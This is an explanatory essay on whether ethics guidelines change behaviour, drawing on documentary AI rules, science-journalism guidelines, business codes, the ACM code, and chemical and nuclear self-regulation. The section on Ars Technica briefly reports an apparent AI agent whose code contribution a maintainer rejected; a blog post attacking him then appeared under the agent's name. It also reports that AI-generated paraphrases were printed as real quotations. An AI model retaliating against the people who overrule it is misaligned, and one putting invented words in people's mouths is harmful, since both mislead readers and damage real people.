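The Alliance wasn't quite first, either. In September 2023, the American public broadcaster PBS issued a memo calling for labels on all AI-generated content. The Alliance's founders nonetheless argued in Axios' *The fight to keep documentaries real* (2024) that no professional code governed how documentary makers used AI.

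### Who has adopted them

More than 50 individual filmmakers endorsed the guidelines at their launch, along with the International Documentary Association, the Documentary Producers Alliance and the Directors Guild of Canada. In March 2025 the founders said in the Los Angeles Times (2025) that more than 50 organisations had endorsed them. An endorsement commits the signer to very little. Ken Burns, who signed, had told Aufderheide's team that he chose an untypical photograph of the politician Huey Long's bodyguards because it made his point faster. He could still do that after signing, because the photograph was real.

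Broadcasters have mostly kept to their own rules. *POV*, a long-running documentary series on PBS, endorsed the Alliance's guidelines when they came out, but PBS itself had not. However, one of PBS's standards directors sits on the Alliance's advisory board, and its standards website carries an article by the Alliance's founders, *Archival Producers Alliance Develops Guidelines for AI Use in Documentaries*. NBC's educational arm endorsed the guidelines, but NBC News did not. CBS News was stricter than the Alliance. Its head of standards told Nieman Lab that it did not let staff use AI to re-create historical events or replace archive footage.

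The Alliance also sent its text to Netflix, Amazon, Apple, Hulu and National Geographic. Netflix published its own AI rules for production partners in August 2025. According to TV Technology's *Netflix Lays Out Guidance for Using Generative AI in Content Production*, partners must report any planned use of generative AI, get written approval if generated material will appear in the finished programme, and avoid content that viewers could mistake for real events. *Netflix wants its partners to follow these rules when using gen AI* presents the rules as a reaction to the trouble over *What Jennifer Did*.

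The connection is plausible, but Netflix's public rules don't apply to documentaries. Token Runner's *Animating the Archive* (2026), an article on a small website about AI, quotes Netflix as saying that documentaries get "separate, specific guidance". Token Runner looked for that guidance but found no published version, so outsiders can't compare it with the Alliance's.

Many funders accept a shared application form that has included optional questions about AI since 2025. Applicants can explain why they want to use it, how it may affect their subjects' communities and how they will tell the audience. The changes drew on *Filmmaker Survey* (Tyner, Kozanecka and colleagues, 2025), a survey of 146 independent documentary filmmakers run jointly by the Alliance, Google, the Sundance Institute and the International Documentary Association. About 70% of respondents thought it important to tell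 funders how they used AI, and 68% thought it important to tell audiences.

Filmmakers with strong opinions about AI were probably more likely to answer the survey, and Google sells AI tools. Funders can withhold money, so their questions carry more weight than the guidelines alone. It is unknown whether funders turn people down over their answers. The survey team left tracking how funders use the questions to future work.

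Festivals and professional bodies have mainly helped to spread the guidelines. The Sundance Institute's online school, Sundance Collab, offered a session called *Advisor Studio Navigating Generative AI with the Archival Producers Alliance Tool Kit*, but no major festival seems to make the guidelines a condition of entry. In December 2025 the Producers Guild of America's magazine printed advice from the Archival Producers Alliance (2025) with a note that the guild had neither vetted nor endorsed it.

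### Ava DuVernay's *14th*

Two years after the launch, the prominent director Ava DuVernay did almost exactly what one clause of the guidelines warns about. Her documentary *14th* is about the Fourteenth Amendment, which has made nearly everyone born in the United States a citizen since 1868. Its first half includes photographs of Black Americans from the years after slavery. DuVernay used AI to make some of the photographs appear to have depth, and to make the people in others move. A Decider writer quoted by Token Runner saw them "blink, laugh, and fidget, just as they might on film".

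DuVernay's defence appears in The A.V. Club's *Ava DuVernay invites you to make up your own mind about AI* (2026). She said her team had animated public-domain photographs but had not fabricated a person or made anyone say something they had not said. People had told her that the animation brought them closer to the period. She compared the effect of depth to that of a stereoscope, a viewer that makes a pair of flat pictures look three-dimensional.

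Critics mostly disliked the animation. Searles (2026), in *14th review* for RogerEbert.com, thought it had no real narrative purpose and showed no respect for the people in the photographs. In The A.V. Club's *AI documentaries won't let the dead rest* (2026), Monica Castillo called the moving figures ghoulish and argued that DuVernay could have hired actors or left the photographs alone. Adlakha (2026), in *'14th' Review*, said the treatment of archive images cast doubt even on the film's artistic aims. Sight and Sound's *14th review* (2026) was warmer about the film as a whole, but found the animation uncanny and the attempt "questionable".

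These complaints are largely about taste and respect. The Alliance instead warns in its guidelines that turning a photograph into a moving image could imply that a film camera was at an event when it was not. Many viewers will know that nobody could have filmed these people in the 1860s or 1870s, because practical film cameras did not exist until around 1890. Others may not know this, and even those who do may assume that the person really smiled that way.

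DuVernay's defence only partly answers this. Public domain status concerns copyright and has no bearing on whether viewers are misled. She is right that she did not invent a person or a speech, which makes the alteration less serious than a fabricated interview. But adding a laugh makes real people appear to do something they did not do, which the Alliance lists among the uses that need extra diligence. Token Runner suggested that she could rely on the exemption for retouching and restoration, but that seems doubtful because the exemption covers only minor alterations.

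The guidelines would still allow the animation if the film disclosed it to its audience. DuVernay spoke about it openly at festivals, but someone who finds the film on Netflix may not have read her interviews. As of late October, Token Runner had found no review, trailer or press note that mentioned a label, and could not confirm whether the film had one. That is weak evidence that the film had no label, because reviewers seldom describe captions or credits. The people in the photographs cannot consent, and their descendants, if anyone could identify them, might disagree with one another.

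The guidelines had no visible effect on what happened to the film. The New York Film Festival and AFI Fest both showed it, and it opened in cinemas on 27 November and on Netflix on 4 December. Bad reviews were the only penalty, and they were partly about other faults. In The A.V. Club's *Ava DuVernay's follow-up constitutional documentary 14th is a slop-ridden mess* (2026), Castillo gave it a C-minus and also complained about its repetitive graphics and loose structure. Token Runner measured the film against the Alliance's guidelines, but the reviewers argued mainly from their own sense of decency.

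Netflix has a strong financial reason to want more of this material. In July 2026 its co-chief executive, Ted Sarandos, told investors that the company had produced 17 minutes of AI-enhanced footage for *The American Experiment*, a five-part documentary, "twice as fast and at half the cost" (Gerut, 2026, *Netflix used AI to produce 17 minutes of a documentary*).

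## Did science journalism's guidelines reduce exaggeration?

A newspaper story about a new study usually misleads through its wording, since science reporters rarely have a scene to stage or a photograph to animate. Scientific journals, by contrast, have to check researchers' images for manipulation. The reporter presents a link as a cause, applies a result from mice to people, or leaves out that the study had only twelve subjects. The usual fault is exaggeration rather than invention, because most such stories have some basis in the research.

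British scientists and journalists agreed on ten guidelines against exaggeration in 2012. No study isolates the guidelines' effect, and the nearest thing to a before-and-after comparison shows almost no change in news stories by 2014. University press releases became more cautious after 2014, but other influences could explain that.

### How a true number can mislead

Suppose researchers follow people for ten years and find that 2 in 10,000 of those who eat a certain sausage develop a rare cancer, against 1 in 10,000 of those who don't. A newspaper can truthfully report that the risk doubles, which is the relative risk, a comparison of the two groups. The absolute risk is each group's chance of getting the disease, and it is higher by only 1 in 10,000 among those who eat the sausage. If the figures had been 2,000 and 1,000 in 10,000, the headline would have been the same, but the difference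 would have been 1,000 cases in every 10,000 people. Readers deciding whether to give up the sausage need the absolute figures.

Another problem with the headline "Sausages double cancer risk" is that it presents sausages as the cause. The researchers only observed what people chose to eat, and sausage eaters may also smoke more or exercise less. A randomised trial gives much better evidence of a cause because researchers assign people to groups at random, so the groups should otherwise be alike. Observational studies can sometimes support a causal claim too, if they are large, other researchers have repeated them, and they account for other differences between the groups, but a single small study can't.

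### Vaccines, modified crops and a press office for science

In February 1998 the *Lancet*, a leading medical journal, published a paper by Andrew Wakefield and colleagues about twelve children with bowel and developmental problems. Some of the parents thought the problems had begun after the measles, mumps and rubella (MMR) vaccine. That August, before any journal had reviewed his results, the biochemist Árpád Pusztai said on British television that genetically modified (GM) potatoes had harmed rats. Newspapers covered both claims heavily for years.

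Many of the reporters did not normally cover science. In evidence to the Academy of Medical Sciences, the Science Media Centre, a London press office for scientists, cited a parliamentary analysis which found that general news and consumer affairs journalists wrote most of the GM stories. The Centre added that they often got the science wrong. Political and general reporters also covered much of the MMR story. A poll later showed that most of the British public thought medical experts were evenly divided over the vaccine, when nearly all experts considered it safe. Reporters had quoted one or two dissenters against one or two defenders, as they might in a story about politics, and hadn't explained how few dissenters there were.

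In *after the Leveson inquiry, what future for science coverage?*, Fiona Fox, the Centre's chief executive, blames this coverage for part of the damage that followed, which included thousands of measles cases and some deaths. Vaccination rates took fourteen years to recover. Fox's position gives her an interest in the argument, but she accepts that the media were not solely responsible. The *Lancet* had published the paper and did not retract it until 2010.

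The Science Media Centre opened in 2002, after a House of Lords inquiry into science and society. Fox told a Reuters Institute podcast in 2022 that scientists had set it up and that no editor was going to do what she said. Her staff therefore tried to be useful to reporters. When news broke that a Chinese scientist had edited the genes of two babies, they asked dozens of experts to react, and within about an hour they had the first quotes ready for reporters to paste into their stories.

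One of the Centre's early controversies was over a BBC drama, co-written by the editor of the *Guardian*, in which genes from a GM crop spread to animals and people with disastrous results. Lord May, then president of the Royal Society, called it propaganda full of errors. Fox accepted far-fetched fiction, but she objected to this drama because the BBC had presented it as a contribution to public debate and planned discussions with experts around it.

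Some critics think the Centre has made science reporters too dependent on it. Connie St Louis, who ran a science journalism course at City University London, was among them. The criticism has some merit, because reporters who paste in quotes from the Centre hear only from experts it has chosen, and those experts are less likely to point them towards misconduct in science. The Centre says that "boat rocking" journalism about science is extremely rare in Britain. Without the Centre, though, a reporter with an hour to write about coffee and cancer might have had no outside comment at all.

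### The ten guidelines

The guidelines came out of an inquiry into the press. The government appointed a judge, Lord Justice Leveson, to lead it in 2011 after journalists at the *News of the World* had hacked people's phones. Fox told Leveson that bad science reporting could do as much harm as hacking. She also claimed that if he locked the best scientists and science journalists in a room, they would soon agree on the basics of good reporting. He asked her to produce a list of those basics.

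The Science Media Centre's *10 best practice guidelines for reporting science & health stories* (2012), which the Centre sent to him on 31 May 2012, fit on a single page. Under the guidelines, reporters should state where a story comes from, describe the size and type of study, and say whether there is evidence that one thing causes the other. They should also explain how far the research has got, such as whether it involved cells in a laboratory or human patients, and when a treatment might realistically be available. When reporting that "cupcakes double cancer risk", for example, they should give the risk of that cancer with and without cupcakes, if the paper or press release includes it.

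The drafters also wanted reporters to compare a new finding with earlier evidence, consult outside experts, and be wary of exaggeration by scientists and in press releases. Reporters should not add health advice that the researchers didn't give, or call something a cure when it isn't. The last guideline is that headlines must not mislead or use quotation marks to "dress up overstatement". Fox particularly objected to headlines because sub-editors often write them after the science reporter has gone home. On the day she gave evidence, the headline "Once they were blind, now they can see" had appeared above a careful report on a tiny safety trial of stem cells for an eye disease.

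Scientists, science reporters, editors and sub-editors all helped to draft the list. The Centre considers this an advantage over earlier guidelines, which scientists wrote alone. The mix of drafters may also explain why the guidelines are so undemanding. The drafters said the list was not a "prescriptive checklist", and reporters need to mention a study's main limitations only "if space" allows, so an editor short of space can cut the limitations first and still follow the guidelines.

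Leveson's report came out that November, and *Leveson on science* (Hunt, 2012) collected its passages on science. Leveson thought science reporting was "generally accurate and responsible" but wanted more care in reporting scares and breakthroughs. One of his examples was the coverage of a study that projected global warming of between 2 and 11 degrees. The scientists had emphasised at the press briefing that the vast majority of their models came out at around 2, but almost all the newspapers put 11 in the headline.

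Leveson praised the guidelines and said any new regulator "should bear them closely in mind", according to the Science Media Centre's website. He did not propose making them compulsory. The Independent Press Standards Organisation (IPSO), which most national newspapers joined in 2014, enforces the Editors' Code, an older set of rules with a general clause on accuracy. A smaller regulator, Impress, has its own code. Neither regulator seems to have adopted the ten guidelines. IPSO can make a newspaper correct a misleading story, but a reporter who leaves out the absolute risk does not break a rule just by doing so.

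Fox expected many scientists to be disappointed that there was no "iron glove" behind the judge's praise, but the journalists who had helped her thought newsdesks would be more receptive to advice nobody had imposed on them.

### Guidelines that already existed

The guidelines were loosely a response to the MMR and GM controversies, because coverage of those controversies led to the Centre, which wrote the guidelines. But they came fourteen years after the *Lancet* paper, and the immediate prompt was a phone-hacking scandal. They don't meet the stricter definition of a reactive rule either, because the Social Issues Research Centre, the Royal Society and the Royal Institution had already issued guidelines on science and health communication in 2001 that covered much the same ground, including how to report risks.

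Specialist writers also had rules. The Association of Health Care Journalists, an American body, published a statement of principles in 2004. It told members to understand how medical research works and not to make bold claims about a drug's effectiveness based on the earliest human trials, which mainly test safety. The association was responding to an ongoing concern rather than to one bad story, because people base decisions about their health on the news.

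The 2001 guidelines were partly a response to the GM and MMR coverage. The Centre's 2012 guidelines were much shorter and, unlike the earlier ones, involved newspaper editors and had a judge's endorsement.

### Where the exaggeration starts

The most influential study of exaggeration in science news, *The association between exaggeration in health related science news and academic press releases* (Sumner, Vivian-Griffiths and colleagues, 2014), appeared two years later. It compared 462 press releases on health-related research, issued by twenty leading British universities in 2011, with the scientific papers behind them and the 668 news stories that resulted. A press release or news story counted as exaggerated if it claimed more than the paper did, for example by saying that drinking wine caused a disease when the paper said only that the two were associated.

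Researchers compared press releases with the papers they described, looking for stronger causal claims, more direct health advice, and conclusions about people drawn from research on animals, cells or simulations. Each kind of exaggeration appeared in at least a third of press releases. News stories usually contained exaggeration when the press release did, and seldom did otherwise.

The researchers then repeated the study on other samples. *Exaggerations and Caveats in Press Releases and Health-Related Science News* (Sumner, Vivian-Griffiths and colleagues, 2016) studied 534 press releases from journals such as *Nature* and the *Lancet*. *The association between exaggeration in health-related science news and academic press releases* (Bratton, Adams and colleagues, 2019) sampled 348 press releases from the same twenty universities, dating from the first halves of 2014 and 2015.

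| Sample | Kind of exaggeration | Press releases that exaggerated | News that exaggerated if the press release did | News that exaggerated if it did not |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Universities, 2011 | Cause | 33% | 81% | 18% |
| Universities, 2011 | Animals to people | 36% | 86% | 10% |
| Universities, 2011 | Advice | 40% | 58% | 17% |
| Journals, 2011 | Cause | 21% | 80% | 26% |
| Journals, 2011 | Advice | 23% | 46% | 25% |
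| Universities, 2014–15 | Cause | 27% | 82% | 16% |
| Universities, 2014–15 | Animals to people | 21% | 72% | 9% |
| Universities, 2014–15 | Advice | 51% | 49% | 60% |

The result for causal claims is solid, since it hardly varied between samples. In Sumner and colleagues' 2011 sample, exaggerated news was about four and a half times as common after an exaggerated press release as after other releases (81% against 18%). Their often-quoted figure of 20 is easy to misread as "twenty times as common", but it is an odds ratio, which compares odds of roughly 4 to 1 in favour of exaggeration with odds of 4.5 to 1 against.

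The result for advice did not hold up, probably because the measure was poor. If a study linked chocolate to better health and a press officer added a warning against eating too much, the coders had to count the warning as exaggerated advice. Some press officers and journalists told the researchers that they sometimes had a duty to add such advice. The Centre's guideline against suggesting advice that nobody has offered would rule out this sensible warning too.

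All these studies measure exaggeration against the scientific paper, but papers exaggerate too. In a later sample of 168 observational studies, about 40% of the papers made causal claims, and a reporter who repeated one of those claims would have been counted as accurate.

Scientists share the blame with press officers. Sumner and colleagues assign most of the responsibility to the scientists, because universities rarely issue a press release without their approval. In a small survey, a surprising number of scientists admitted that their own press releases had gone too far. Press officers have told the Science Media Centre that scientists push them to hype results, that some institutions set targets for the number of press releases, and that caveats put journalists off. The Centre suggested marking press releases with traffic-light colours to show how preliminary the research was. The Academy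 of Medical Sciences later introduced similar labels without the colours.

There is little evidence that caveats and caution reduce news coverage, though many people believe they do. In the 2011 university sample, exaggerated press releases were seven percentage points more likely to make the news in each of the three categories. These differences were not statistically significant, but the margins of error allow for a difference of more than twenty points. A Dutch study of 129 press releases found that exaggeration made coverage about 1.5 times as likely. Better evidence comes from an experiment that Bratton and colleagues describe, in which trainee journalists judged press releases that were identical except for the strength of the causal claim and the presence of a caveat. Neither affected which stories they chose. They cared more about the topic and how many readers it would interest.

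### What changed after 2012

Nobody set out to test the Centre's guidelines, but the Cardiff University researchers behind these studies collected news from before and after the guidelines were issued. *Causal overstatements reduced in press releases following academic study of health news* (Bratton, Adams and colleagues, 2020) has the most useful figures. It counted only claims that one thing "causes" or "can cause" another, because readers don't consistently distinguish between milder phrases such as "linked to" and "might increase".

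By that measure, 32% of news stories about observational research overstated the evidence in 2011, a year before the guidelines, and 30% did in the first half of 2014. If newsrooms had generally followed the guidelines, the share should have fallen further. The drafters had also urged reporters to be warier of press releases, but the table suggests that they were not, since they repeated 81% of exaggerated causal claims in 2011 and 82% in 2014–15.

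This is still weak evidence that the guidelines failed. The margin of error for 2014 runs from 17% to 47%, which is too wide to rule out a substantial improvement. The later samples also include foreign news outlets, whose reporters may never have heard of the Centre. Newspapers were losing money and staff in those years, so exaggeration might have become worse without the guidelines. A proper test would compare newsrooms that adopted the guidelines with similar ones that did not, and nobody has done that.

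Bratton and colleagues tested whether the 2014 study of exaggeration, rather than the guidelines, had changed the behaviour of the universities it criticised. The study came out in December 2014, so they compared press releases from the first half of that year with those from the first half of 2015. The share with overstated causal claims fell from 28% to 13%. The researchers had an interest in finding that their earlier paper had worked, but they removed references to the year so that the people coding the press releases couldn't tell which period they came from.

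This large fall may not mean much, because the sample was only 98 press releases. The rate in 2011 had been 19%, so 2014 may have been a bad year, as the researchers acknowledge, and the rate may then have returned to normal. They also found that overstatement in the news fell from 30% to 20%, about what one would expect if reporters went on copying press releases as before, but the sample was too small to rule out chance.

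The other improvement was in claims about animal research. In 2011, 36% of press releases about studies on animals, cells or simulations made them sound like research on people. By 2014–15 this had fallen to 21%. Bratton and colleagues think the main reason was the Concordat on Openness on Animal Research, which most of the universities signed from May 2014. Some press officers had avoided mentioning animals for fear that activists would protest at their laboratories. Universities that signed the concordat promised to mention animal research in their press releases.

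That explanation is plausible, although some of the press releases date from before May 2014 and an earlier declaration in 2012 may have had some effect. Over the same period, the share of press releases with exaggerated causal claims fell only from 33% to 27%, which could easily be due to chance. The universities had not signed anything about causal claims, and it is harder to check whether a press officer has been careful enough about them than whether a press release mentions mice as promised.

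### A trial that rewrote press releases

Adams, Challenger and colleagues (2019), in *Claims of causality in health news*, ran an experiment to test whether more careful press releases would produce more careful news. Over the 20 months to May 2017, nine British press offices at universities, journals and research funders sent the researchers their health press releases before issuing them. The researchers randomly assigned 312 of the releases to four groups.

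In one group, the researchers suggested changes to match the headline and main claims to the evidence, such as "may increase cancer risk" for an observational study. In another, they added a sentence explaining whether the study could show cause and effect. A third group got both changes. In the control group, they replaced an irrelevant word with a synonym, such as "drink" for "beverage". Press officers could reject any suggestion. The researchers then examined 2,257 resulting news stories.

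The effects were small. When the researchers proposed changes to the claims in press releases, 56% of news headlines matched the evidence, compared with 52% when they did not. Almost all of this gain came from press releases that received both changes, and changing the claims alone did not help. The main text of the stories did not clearly improve.

The trial was a weak test because the press releases in the different groups ended up similar. Press officers turned down many of the suggestions, including more than half of those for headlines. More encouragingly, many of their drafts were already careful. In 2014 and 2015, fewer than 10% of the same offices' press releases on observational research carried an explicit caveat about cause, compared with more than 30% of the drafts they sent in for the trial. The offices may have been more careful because researchers were watching. They had also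 volunteered, and may have begun to change before they joined.

The researchers also compared press releases by their final content, regardless of group. News headlines matched the evidence 60% of the time when the press release's headline did, and 32% when it didn't. This difference is much bigger, but the comparison isn't randomized. A complicated study, for example, might make both the press officer and the reporter more careful. The figures for explicit caveats are more persuasive. One in five news stories included a caveat about cause and effect when the press release had one, compared with fewer than one in a hundred when it didn't, so reporters very likely got those caveats from the press release.

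Careful press releases got as much coverage as the others. In the randomised comparison, 55% of press releases made the news whether or not the researchers had proposed changes to the claims. Press officers can therefore be more cautious with little loss of coverage, and the more cautious claims sometimes reach readers. The trial does not show whether a list of guidelines would persuade press officers to be more cautious. The researchers rewrote the claims themselves, one press release at a time, and many of their suggestions were still rejected.

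### Invented quotations at Ars Technica

AI has added fabricated quotes, a less subtle problem, to science and technology reporting. On 13 February 2026 the website Ars Technica published an article about Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer who helps maintain popular open-source software. Shambaugh had rejected a contribution from what seemed to be an AI agent, a program that carries out tasks on its own. A blog post attacking him then appeared under the agent's name. The article attributed several sentences to Shambaugh's blog that he had never written. 404 Media's *Ars Technica Pulls Article With AI Fabricated Quotes About AI Generated Article* reproduces one that most readers would have had no reason to doubt, a bland remark about how hard it will become to tell human intent from machine output.

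In *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, Shambaugh guessed that a chatbot had failed to open his blog, which blocks AI programs, and had made up plausible quotes instead. Benj Edwards, the site's senior AI reporter, who co-wrote the article, gave a different explanation. He said he was in bed with Covid and a fever when he tried to extract quotes from the blog with an experimental AI tool. When the tool refused, he pasted the text into ChatGPT to find out why, then mistook the resulting paraphrase for Shambaugh's words. He did not check the quotes against the blog. He said his co-author was not involved in the error.

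Ars Technica already had a written policy on AI. Its editor-in-chief, Ken Fisher, said in a note on 15 February that the site did not allow AI-generated material unless it was clearly labelled and used for demonstration. "That rule is not optional, and it was not followed here," he wrote. He also cited a much older principle, that a direct quotation must reflect what the source actually said, which would have covered the case even without an AI policy.

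The site withdrew the whole article. 404 Media reported that it disappeared on the day of publication, while TheWrap's *Ars Technica Fires Reporter Over AI-Generated Quotes* dates the removal to two days later, when Fisher's note replaced it. Edwards had lost his job by the end of the month, as Dupré first reported in *Ars Technica Fires Reporter After AI Controversy Involving Fabricated Quotes*. On 27 February the creative director, Aurich Lawson, told readers that the site would publish a guide "in the coming weeks" explaining how it did and did not use AI, but he did not announce a new rule for staff.

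Ars Technica enforced its policy, and Edwards knew about it. In his apology, he said that AI-generated articles were against company policy and that the site had always respected this. He seems to have understood the policy as a ban on having AI write the article, which he had not done. He had used AI earlier, to collect material, and its words ended up in the article attributed to Shambaugh. A rule requiring reporters to check every quotation against the original before publication would have helped him more, whatever software he used.

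Tobitt's running list of similar mistakes, *AI in journalism* (2026), includes one at the *New York Times*, which printed an AI-generated summary of a Canadian politician's views as a direct quotation. The *Wisconsin State Journal* fired a journalist over a story in which AI had made up a business owner, a business and a quotation. According to CJR's *How to Develop AI Guidelines* (2026), that case led another newsroom, Wisconsin Watch, to start writing its own policy. Its state bureau chief, Matthew DeFour, believed his editors would have caught the error anyway, but his reporters wanted to know what the rules were.

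## Do ethics codes change what people do?

Reporters may want written rules, as those at Wisconsin Watch did, but that doesn't show that the rules change how people behave. Researchers have tested the effect of codes on students, managers, programmers and whole industries, with conflicting results. The results are most favourable in surveys of people about codes at their own workplace, and less favourable in studies that use other methods. Codes seem to work best where somebody checks compliance and can penalise breaches.

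### Do journalists use their codes?

Researchers have studied managers more than journalists. Boeyink (1994), in *How Effective Are Codes of Ethics*, remarked that codes had spread dramatically through newsrooms, but that there had been little research on how they affected journalists' behaviour. The study examined the part codes had played in real cases at three newsrooms. This is better than asking reporters what they would do in an imaginary case, though three newsrooms cannot represent a profession.

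Many journalists rarely consult their codes. According to the Australian news site Crikey, a researcher named Varley interviewed 30 journalists at the Herald and Weekly Times, a Melbourne newspaper publisher. Twenty-four said they had read the company's professional practice policy, but only three said they had ever referred to it in their work. The first figure is probably too high, since few people like to admit they haven't read their employer's rules. The second may understate the policy's influence, because someone who remembers a rule doesn't need to look it up.

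For *But Will Reporters Use Them?*, Shepard (1994) asked a handful of American reporters about their ethics codes, and their answers gave a similar impression. They consulted dictionaries far more often than their codes and mostly relied on instinct in ethical matters. One reporter did not know whether the *Washington Post* had a code after working there for eleven years.

The newspaper chain Gannett made every employee read and sign its two-page corporate code each year, according to Poynter (2002). In 1998, a reporter at one of its papers, the *Cincinnati Enquirer*, still broke into the voicemail of the banana company Chiquita for a story. The next year, Gannett issued eight pages of principles for its newsrooms. The reporter almost certainly knew that hacking was not allowed, so a longer code probably would not have stopped him.

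### What 79 studies of business codes found

The largest body of research concerns companies. *The Effectiveness of Business Codes*, a 2008 review by Kaptein and Schwartz, found 79 empirical studies. Codes were effective in 35% of them and weakly effective in 16%, but had no significant effect in 33%. Another 14% had mixed results, and one study found that a code could do harm.

A tally like this counts every study equally, but some were much better than others. One used 17 questionnaires and another 10,000. Most of the studies (61%) relied on people's perceptions of what happened at work. In one survey, 91% of managers said they were satisfied with their own company's code, but their satisfaction is weak evidence that the code changed anyone's behaviour. As a consultant, Kaptein had helped more than forty companies develop codes, so he had no obvious reason to play down the favourable studies.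 He and Schwartz still concluded that surveys of perceptions are not an adequate basis for judging whether codes work.

Experiments avoid that problem but have others. In 1979 Hegarty and Sims had 165 business students make decisions about paying kickbacks. Students who had received a letter from the company's president supporting ethical behaviour made fewer unethical decisions than those whose letter did not mention it. But a letter from the president is not quite a code, and the students had no jobs to lose. In a 1987 experiment by Laczniak and Inderrieden, also with students, codes made a difference only when they came with sanctions.

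Only four of the studies used more or less objective records of conduct. Mathews compared 485 American manufacturers with and without codes by the civil actions that four federal agencies brought against them between 1973 and 1980. Codes had a slight effect that was not statistically significant. Kaptein and Schwartz object that a company in legal trouble has more reason to write a code, and that regulators may watch companies with codes more closely. Either problem would make codes look less useful than they are.

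The most encouraging of these records comes from Schiphol Airport in Amsterdam, where damage to its vehicles had fallen by 25% six months after the airport introduced a code. Kaptein was one of the researchers. Vehicle damage is much easier to count than misleading photographs, however. Staff had also presumably heard a lot about the code in those months, and according to the review, enthusiasm often fades.

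The one study that found harm, by the Ethics Resource Center in 1994, looked at how companies introduced their codes. Employees thought worse of their workplace's ethics if the company had only issued a code, but better if it had also provided training and an ethics office. This is again a study of perceptions, but it makes sense that staff would grow cynical about a document that nobody seemed to use.

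### The ACM code and the cheat software

The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), the largest professional society in computing, says its code should serve as a basis for ethical decisions. McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill (2018), in *Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?*, tested this on 63 software engineering students and 105 professional developers. They first tried interviewing people about their own ethical decisions, but the interviewees were uncomfortable, so they wrote short scenarios instead, based mainly on questions programmers had posted online and on an earlier study.

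Each participant imagined joining a company as a lead developer. The researchers told about half of them, chosen at random, that the company had strong ethical standards. They told the others that its culture was based on the ACM code, and showed them a short version with a link to the full text. Everyone then chose between two actions in each of 11 scenarios, or said they were unsure. The code made no statistically significant difference to the answers in any scenario, for either students or professionals.

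One scenario resembled the Volkswagen emissions scandal, in which Volkswagen's software detected official tests and cut the car's pollution only while they lasted. Among the professionals who saw the code of ethics, 21 of 49 (43%) were willing to write such software, compared with 21 of 56 (38%) among those who did not see it. With so few people, the margin of error runs from about 13 percentage points fewer willing people in the group that saw the code to 24 points more, so the experiment could have missed a modest benefit. Both groups had heard that ethics mattered to the company in the experiment, so the comparison tested only what the text of the code added.

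This experiment replicated one from 1998, in which Cleek and Leonard tested a corporate code on business students and also found no significant effect. Both studies measured what people said they would do shortly after seeing a code, so neither could detect the effect of working under one for years.

The news may have had more influence than the code. After the questionnaire, 19 students mentioned that they recognised the Volkswagen story. None of them had been willing to write the cheat software, compared with 12 of the other 44. McNamara and colleagues suggest that reminding developers of notorious cases could work better than giving them principles. That is worth trying, but the study did not randomly assign which students knew about Volkswagen. Students who follow the news may be more careful anyway, and those who recognised the story could guess which answer was respectable.

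### Responsible Care after Bhopal

In December 1984 a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people and damaged the reputation of the whole American chemical industry. In 1989 the industry's main trade association, the Chemical Manufacturers Association, created a programme called Responsible Care and made it a condition of membership. The programme had ten principles and six codes containing more than 100 management practices, on subjects from pollution to emergency planning.

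The codes required companies to organise certain activities but set no targets for the results. A member had to work continually to reduce its waste, for example, but could decide by how much. Members assessed their own progress, and their chief executives signed the assessments. *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) reports that the association had never expelled a member for falling short. One of its board members described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". This was partly because competition law often limits the penalties that rival companies can impose on one another.

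King and Lenox could compare members with non-members because American factories must report their toxic emissions to the government. They used reports from 3,606 chemical plants between 1987 and 1996, weighted each chemical by how poisonous it was, and adjusted for each plant's size and what it made. Companies that joined were already dirtier than similar companies that did not. Emissions fell by nearly 50% across the industry, so members could truthfully report great progress, but they improved no faster than non-members.

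In some of the calculations, members improved more slowly than non-members. The difference was no longer statistically significant once King and Lenox allowed for lasting differences between companies, so they were cautious about concluding that the programme had done harm.

The results in *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?* (Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, 2013) were less reassuring. Across 3,278 plants between 1988 and 2001, membership of the programme raised toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9%. Pollution was falling by about 4% a year at the time, so the increase offset nearly four years of decline. The researchers tried to separate the effect of membership from differences between companies that chose to join and those that didn't. An earlier version, *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, gives an example. If local pressure over a plant in New Jersey leads a company to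 join, its plant in Louisiana joins too, although nothing about the Louisiana plant prompted the decision. Comparing plants like the one in Louisiana with similar plants outside the programme should show what membership does.

The results for accidents were different. *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents* (2013), by the same two economists, Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, found that membership reduced accidents by 2.99 a year for every 100 plants, or 69.3%. That estimate assumes that regulators' pressure over pollution made companies more likely to join but did not itself affect accidents. The assumption is debatable, since a company that rebuilds a plant to satisfy a pollution inspector may also make it safer. Another method gave a much smaller reduction of 0.66 accidents per 100 plants.

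If both results are right, the programme worked where members already had good reason to follow its advice. A company has good reason to prevent explosions, which wreck its own plant, but less reason to cut pollution, because much of the harm falls on the neighbours.

The programme also helped the industry's reputation. Barnett and King, in *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors*, found that one company's accident did less harm to other chemical companies after the association set up the programme. The members had wanted this protection, but it may also have weakened the pressure on them to cut pollution.

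The association later tried to fix the lack of outside checks by requiring every member, from 2005, to be certified by a third party. Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna (2019), in *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs*, studied 821 plants from 1996 to 2010 and found no discernible effect on emissions. Li, Khanna and Vidovic (2018), in *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents*, studied 1,136 plants over the same years and found no significant effect on accidents. Perhaps the certifiers confirmed that members had the right procedures, but those procedures had never required a particular result.

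King argues in Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?* that successful programmes need both impartial checks and an outside threat to discipline members. The American nuclear industry had both, but certification supplied only the checks.

### The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations

In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. A presidential commission concluded that meeting the government's requirements was not enough, and told the industry to "set and police its own standards of excellence". That year the utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). Every American utility with a nuclear plant is a member.

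INPO sends teams to inspect plants. GAO's *NRC's Relationship With the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations* (1991), a report by Congress's auditors, said the visits were about 17 months apart. INPO had no legal authority over the utilities and kept its reports confidential. It relied on pressure from other utilities, which had good reason to apply it because another accident anywhere could turn the public against all of them. According to Claims Journal (2010), chief executives had to attend meetings about the evaluations, and those with poorly performing plants had to answer to the others.

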